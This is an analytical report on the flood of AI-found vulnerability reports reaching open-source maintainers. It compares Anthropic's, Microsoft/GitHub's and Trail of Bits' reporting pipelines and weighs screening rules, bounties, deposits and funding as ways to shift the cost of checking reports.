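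*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) examines more systematically when a second model can detect the first one's errors. It uses the second model to calculate how unlikely the words of the first model's answer are. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, this measure had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. AUROC is the chance that a measure rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing scores 0.5.

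Scores varied widely around the average, depending on the pair of models. When Qwen-7B checked OLMo-7B, a model of similar size from another family, the score on MMLU was 0.90. OLMo-7B's own uncertainty scored 0.50 there, no better than guessing, because the model was often confidently wrong. But when Qwen-7B checked Mistral-7B on a trivia test where the two were about equally accurate, the score was 0.42, worse than guessing. Gorbett and Jana attribute this to gaps in knowledge that the models share. On MMLU, using a checker from a different family mattered more than using a stronger one, while on trivia with supporting text, stronger checkers did better.

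The checking method also matters. The checker scored only 0.51 to 0.60 when asked directly whether an answer was right. On school math problems, it scored 0.90 when it solved the problem itself and compared the answers, though this takes much more computing. A security checker could similarly trace the code before reading the report, much as Agarwal's attackers saw the claim without the argument for it.

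These experiments did not test code, and they used models with at most 8 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading ones. Still, they suggest that Catalini and colleagues' assumption of a large penalty for shared errors is too simple, since the penalty can be small for one pair of models and overwhelming for another.

OpenAI's arrangement is the kind most at risk of shared blind spots, because the same underlying model writes and reviews the code. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge this risk and monitor it by comparing how often authors act on the reviewer's comments about AI-written and human-written code. They consider the rates, 46 and 53 percent, similar enough to suggest that the reviewer still works. But the comparison covers only problems the reviewer noticed, so it would miss any blind spot the reviewer shares with the writer.

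## Who pays for the check: screening, submission rules and rewards

Every check takes somebody's time or money, whether a person, an analyzer or a second model does it. A sender who skips checking a report saves money but leaves the work to a volunteer. In 2026 some companies paid to check their findings before sending them, and several projects changed their rules or rewards to push other senders to do the same.

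### Anthropic's findings, from candidates to fixes

The table shows what had become of a year's worth of Claude's findings in open-source software by November 2, 2026, according to Anthropic's dashboard.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged valid by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported without outside review | 3,225 |
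| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Reports reach maintainers in two ways. Six security firms reproduce candidate vulnerabilities from Anthropic, rate their severity and write up the ones they confirm. Anthropic sends other candidates directly to maintainers, in some cases because they asked for everything, and warns that these may include false positives. Of the 5,087 reports sent to 680 projects, almost two thirds came directly from Anthropic.

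Human review is the slowest step. When Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) appeared on October 8, the company had more than 29,000 candidates and had reviewed about 6,000. Within a month it had nearly 9,000 more candidates but had reviewed only about 400 more. At the first year's average pace, the firms would need more than four years to work through the candidates that nobody had yet reviewed or sent. Confirmed findings are also delayed. Only 1,862 of the 6,009 had reached maintainers through the firms, and Anthropic attributes this to limited capacity.

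Maintainers had patched 12 percent of what they received. In May the share was 14 percent, counting only serious flaws.

### What VulnCheck disputes

Anthropic's true-positive rate of 94.2 percent is the share of reviewed findings that the firms confirmed as real, including known bugs and bugs that the maintainer won't fix. Suppose a firm confirms 94 of 100 findings, but the maintainers already know about 20 of those and another 30 fall outside their threat model. The rate is 94 percent, but the maintainers have only 44 new bugs to fix.

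The rate doesn't cover the 3,225 direct reports. The sample the firms reviewed also wasn't random, because Anthropic gives priority to findings that look serious.

VulnCheck finds it odd that the rate rose from 90.8 percent in May while duplicates and withdrawals accumulated. Its figures come from Anthropic's ledger, a public list of findings that the company has reported or plans to report. Between September 8 and November 2, the number of duplicates in the ledger rose from 2 to more than 1,650. VulnCheck had warned in September that the longer findings wait, the more likely someone else is to find and fix them first, and it sees the duplicates as confirmation.

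According to Anthropic's glossary, a ledger entry marked "duplicate" is the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. Findings that repeat somebody else's report are marked "withdrawn". Anthropic withdrew only 419 entries, some of them for other reasons, such as an edit to the entry.

The duplicates still took up maintainers' time, because Anthropic had already sent them many of these reports. When Anthropic stopped counting duplicates in November, its total for direct reports fell, but it lists no such fall for reports that had gone through the firms. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives the number of direct reports in October as nearly 5,000. The drop from that figure to 3,225 is close to the number of duplicates, so perhaps a third of the direct reports repeated another one. Removing duplicates is one of the easier checks,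 and the sender is better placed to do it because only the sender can see all the reports before they go out.

VulnCheck has better grounds for suspecting that the rate doesn't include feedback from maintainers. If a firm confirms a finding and the maintainer later rejects it, the finding still counts as confirmed in the rate. Anthropic acknowledges that a firm may have wrongly confirmed or rejected a finding.

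The ledger and the dashboard also differ on fixes. VulnCheck counts 217 in the ledger, only 15 more than in September, while the dashboard shows 629. Their totals for reports sent nearly match, though. The 217 fixed entries and the 4,866 that Poireault lists as reported but not fixed add up to 5,083, four fewer than the dashboard's total. The ledger therefore probably lists several hundred patched flaws as merely reported, perhaps because Anthropic withholds most details until the disclosure period ends. VulnCheck has also traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic, which suggests that 217 is too low. Comparing the fixes with all 37,966 candidates makes little sense, because maintainers can't fix flaws that haven't been reported to them.

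Attackers are known to have used only two of those 442 flaws. VulnCheck treats this as a sign that the findings matter little, but it could equally mean that the program works, because flaws that maintainers fix before any attacker finds them are never counted.

Anthropic also sets rules for the reports it sends. In *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, it promises to label AI-found flaws, to include a candidate patch when its tools produce one, and to try to agree on a sustainable pace with a project before sending it large numbers of findings. For reports sent from January 2027, it aims to publish serious flaws after 30 days and others after 45, instead of the current 90. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days. If a maintainer doesn't reply within 15 days, Anthropic will aim to take the finding to an outside coordinator. Shorter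 deadlines protect users if attackers are about to find the same flaw, but Anthropic could escalate a finding while a volunteer maintainer is away for three weeks.

### Ninety-nine reports out of thousands of findings

Microsoft and its code-hosting subsidiary, GitHub, tried much heavier screening in a pilot called Codename MDASH. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, report that the pilot reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 private reports for six projects. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, fewer than one finding in 20 passed the screening.

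*開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Taiwanese news story from 蕃新聞, describes the steps in a trial by Microsoft and GitHub. A Microsoft model scanned the code, and GitHub's security researchers removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then checked by hand that each remaining flaw was real and worked out a fix before anyone wrote to the maintainers. They spent about two days on each project.

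Twelve days for 99 reports comes to about one hour per report if a single researcher handled each project, or nearly seven hours if all seven researchers worked on every project full time. A maintainer of ImageMagick, an image-processing program in the pilot, said that reading and understanding a security report used to take 30 minutes to an hour before any fixing could start. At 30 minutes each, 2,000 raw findings would have taken the maintainers 1,000 hours. The researchers' manual checks took roughly 100 to 700 hours, so the screening probably saved labor overall, as well as moving it from maintainers to paid staff. A filter this strict may also have thrown out real flaws that the maintainers would never hear about.

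By November 15 the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws, but only 14 of the fixes were in a released version. A maintainer of Netty, a networking library in the pilot, said that finding flaws was no longer the bottleneck and that fixing them depended entirely on maintainers' limited time.

Microsoft used the same system on the Linux kernel. *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026) counts 33 CVEs and 38 merged fixes from those reports, along with eight working attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. The security company Trail of Bits runs another program that sends patches as well as reports, and it covers 70 codebases.

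| Program | Reports | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |
| Trail of Bits | 2,036 | 466 | 23% |
| MDASH, six projects | 99 | 55 | 56% |
| MDASH, Linux kernel | 59 | 38 | 64% |

The two small, heavily screened efforts have by far the best record. The number of reports per project doesn't explain this, because MDASH sent about 17 to each of its six projects, while Anthropic sent an average of between seven and eight. Other differences might explain it. MDASH's six projects had all received money and training from a GitHub fund, and their maintainers knew that the reports came from GitHub. Many of Anthropic's reports may also be too recent to have led to fixes. The table therefore can't show how much of the difference is due to screening, but it suggests that maintainers fix the problems in well-prepared reports when they have time.

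### What projects ask of reporters

Most senders can't assign seven researchers to checking, so projects have tried to get senders to check more by changing the submission rules. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (2026) describes the difficulty as getting the amount of friction right, since too much keeps out people and their ideas and too little strains the trust that open source depends on.

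OpenSSF's *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (2026) advises reporters that proof-of-concept code and patches matter "more than ever", and warns about hallucinations and inflated severity scores. Many reporters don't include patches. Stenberg's slides from October describe the reports curl receives as easy to generate, hard to process and rarely containing fixes. *AI Bug Reports Are Drowning Open Source* estimates that requiring a reproducer reduces the proportion of junk tenfold, but this is a blogger's impression, not a measurement. The closest thing to data comes from Liu and colleagues' study, which found a link between reproduction and validity but didn't test a requirement. Requiring reproducers could exclude users who saw a real crash only once, or whose crashing file contains private data.

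Disclosing AI use takes a reporter one sentence, but it saves the maintainer little work unless the maintainer treats disclosed reports differently. Many maintainers seem to do so, since most of the openly AI-discovered reports that Liu and colleagues studied got no reply in the first month. Reporters who expect to be ignored if they disclose AI use have a good reason not to, so honest reporters are the most at risk of being excluded.

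A project could require each report to come from a named person who can answer questions about it. OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, lets almost anybody set up a program that searches projects for bugs and submits reports by itself. Robinson of the OpenSSF told Axios that many people who submit reports now lack the basic knowledge to answer maintainers' follow-up questions. Requiring a named person would at least give maintainers somebody to ask, though that person could still paste each question into a model. It would also exclude researchers who prefer to stay anonymous. Researchers once had strong reasons to hide their names because companies threatened them with lawsuits or prosecution for reporting flaws, but that danger has mostly gone from open source.

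**Public handling.** If reports are public, a reporter can look for duplicates before sending one, and the maintainer has fewer to compare. The Linux kernel has opened a public channel for this reason, according to *AI Bug Reports Are Drowning Open Source*, and curl now discusses its minor and medium flaws publicly. This rule excludes nobody, but it may put users at risk. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarizes Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack, so projects need to release fixes faster. curl's change was only weeks old in early December, too recent to show whether it had reduced duplicates or helped attackers.

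**Limits and bans.** GitHub lets projects limit how many proposed code changes one person can have open. Nicholas Tindle, who maintains AutoGPT, said that knowing a contributor hasn't just sent several bad ones "makes it much easier to want to look." Pipeline Mag's *Open Source Triages AI Slop by Sender, Not Code, and Newcomers Pay* (2026), which its publisher labels as AI-generated, objects that projects then judge code by the age and activity of the account, so human newcomers are restricted too. It recommends rejecting code for reasons anybody can check without knowing the author, such as a failed build or a duplicate. That is sensible, but each of those checks takes some time, unlike a limit on the sender. The limits also apply to code changes rather than security reports, where one excluded message can matter much more. The most extreme limit so far, curl's refusal of all vulnerability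 reports in July, gave its maintainers a rest, and nobody is known to have been harmed by it.

### Changing the reward

Projects introduced bounties when finding a flaw took days of skilled work and few people would do it unpaid. Stenberg gives this reason for curl's bounty in his slides. Now that a model can do much of the searching, the same payment rewards people for sending whatever the model produces.

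Large companies still pay bug bounties. *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports a record total paid to 562 researchers, an average of about $35,600 each. Microsoft can employ people to sort the bad reports from the good. When a volunteer project offers a bounty, it can't hire anyone to do this, so its members spend unpaid hours on reports that earn nothing, in addition to the money the project pays in rewards.

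One compromise is to stop paying for minor flaws, which models find most easily, and reward only the findings that still need expertise. But this also gives reporters a reason to exaggerate severity, and those who wrote to curl's bounty already described almost every flaw as critical. Beginners are most likely to lose out, because their first valid finding is usually minor.

Ending payment leaves other rewards in place. *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV* (Neil, 2026) describes successful contributions as a kind of currency, because GitHub displays them on a user's profile and recruiters look at them. Neil, an open-source maintainer, now receives far more vulnerability reports than ever, often with AI-written fixes, and suspects that a substantial share of contributions come from people improving their profiles. That motive would help explain why bad reports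 also surged at a project that had never paid a bounty.

A deposit works the other way, by charging for failure. Take the earlier example of a $500 bounty and candidates that cost 10 cents each, where sending unchecked candidates pays if more than one in 5,000 is real. If the sender also has to put down $25 and loses it when the project rejects the report, sending pays only if about one in 21 is real:

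($0.10 + $25) / ($500 + $25) ≈ 4.8 percent

A fairly small deposit would therefore make mass submission unprofitable for anyone with very low precision, while hardly affecting an expert who is right half the time. But without a bounty, every reporter would lose money on average. At curl's recent confirmation rate of 15 to 16 percent, a volunteer would lose an average of about $21 per report. People who can't easily send money abroad would drop out, and so would many students. The project would also profit from each rejection, which would put whoever decides whether a rare bug is a vulnerability in an awkward position. LeadDev reports that people have asked Stenberg about charging a deposit and that he pushed back, so curl has no results from trying one.

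A project can also use reputation instead of money to encourage checking. It can read reports from people with good records first, which gives them a reason to check their reports and protect those records. This would answer the complaint of Shah, the experienced researcher who objected to waiting in the same line as everybody else. But it doesn't help a newcomer who has found a real flaw, and who may wait so long for a first verdict that they never build a record. The project could also miss serious flaws, because a report's truth doesn't depend on who sent it.

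In Oyama and colleagues' model, rules against spam discourage honest experts but have no effect on attackers, and all of these measures could have the same problem. No project has published a trial in which it changed only one rule or reward and measured both the hours saved and the real flaws missed.

### Paying the maintainers

The other approach is to leave much of the checking to recipients and give them money or tools for it. The GitHub fund that supported the six MDASH projects has invested more than $500,000 across 50 projects in its fourth round, or about $10,000 per project, according to GitHub's *What 50 open source projects taught us about security*. It also gives maintainers access to security experts, tools and other maintainers, and the training may remain useful after the money is spent. At the $72 an hour that Contrast Security assumed for a security engineer, $10,000 would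 pay for 139 hours, enough to assess between 17 and 70 reports if each takes two to eight hours. The Node.js maintainer who receives 20 to 40 reports a week could receive that many within a month.

In August Anthropic announced a much larger fund for open-source security, worth $35 million. According to TNW (2026), the grants will go to patching flaws in widely used projects, to automating scans and patches in ways that other projects can copy, and to designs that rule out whole classes of attack. But the money comes as credits, presumably for using Anthropic's models. Credits would help a project that needs more computing but do little for one that needs another person to review patches. Small projects are likely to miss out, since the patching grants favor widely used software.

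### Do outside reports still deserve special treatment?

Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead the security team for Google's Go programming language, questions the assumption behind all these measures that maintainers owe outside reports some attention. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026), he starts from the view that open-source maintainers may ignore any suggestion. For years he taught new colleagues that vulnerability reports were the exception, because the reporter gave the project a rare insight and kept it secret until the project could release a fix. In return, the project owed the reporter a quick reply, an investigation and public credit.

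Valsorda thinks neither half of the bargain holds now. Language models are as good as almost any security researcher, and maintainers can run them, so the insight is no longer rare. Attackers can run them too, so keeping a report secret protects users much less. The scarce work is deciding which findings are real. An outsider can't help much with that unless the maintainers already trust them, and Valsorda thinks a project's security inbox is about as noisy as a model's raw output. He concludes that maintainers should spend their time on triage, fast fixes and prevention, and run models themselves in the automatic checks on each code change. Shortly before writing this, he had argued that curl's July pause went too far, but he no longer has an argument that answering reports is the best way to protect users.

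Figures from curl support the comparison with raw output fairly well. About 15 or 16 percent of the reports it received in 2026 described vulnerabilities. The same was true of 1 of the 5 findings reported as vulnerabilities in the Mythos scan in May, and 5 of the 45 from OSS Scanner. The general claim about ability is also plausible. According to Anthropic, the best models' scores on CyberGym, a test of finding vulnerabilities, rose from under 20 percent at the start of 2025 to over 85 percent in 2026.

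The best reply is that a project that runs a model itself once a month will miss flaws that a thousand strangers with the same model will find between them. curl had already added AI code analyzers and AI review when an outsider reported its high-severity HTTP/2 flaw in September. The differences between Contrast Security's repeated scans also support this.

Not all maintainers can run the same models. Valsorda concedes that "anyone" is an exaggeration, but expected freely available models to catch up within one to three months. Even if those models match the leading models of June, the leading models will have improved by then. Valsorda also belongs to a group of professional maintainers with corporate funding. Maintainers without such funding may be unable to afford a thorough search, such as Anthropic's thousand runs on OpenBSD, which cost nearly $20,000. OSS Scanner is free, but Anthropic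 mainly accepts established projects with a critical role in security, typically turns away new ones, and intends the service for teams that can already keep up with verified serious reports.

Valsorda's claim that strangers can't help with triage is the weakest part of the argument. A maintainer who receives a 267-byte file that crashes the program can confirm the crash by running the program on it, without having to trust the sender. The argument is much stronger against reports that contain only a model's prose, which a maintainer could generate for a few cents. A project could reasonably stop promising to answer such reports.

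Valsorda and Madhavapeddy agree that embargoes now protect users less, but their reasons lead to different advice. Publishing a report doesn't help attackers if they can find every flaw on their own, but if they work from public clues, as Madhavapeddy argues, they can still learn where to look from a public report. Which account is more accurate probably depends on the flaw. An embargo does little good for a flaw that three people report in one day. The image library's overflow would still be worth keeping quiet until the photo site had installed the fix, if finding it took a long and expensive search.
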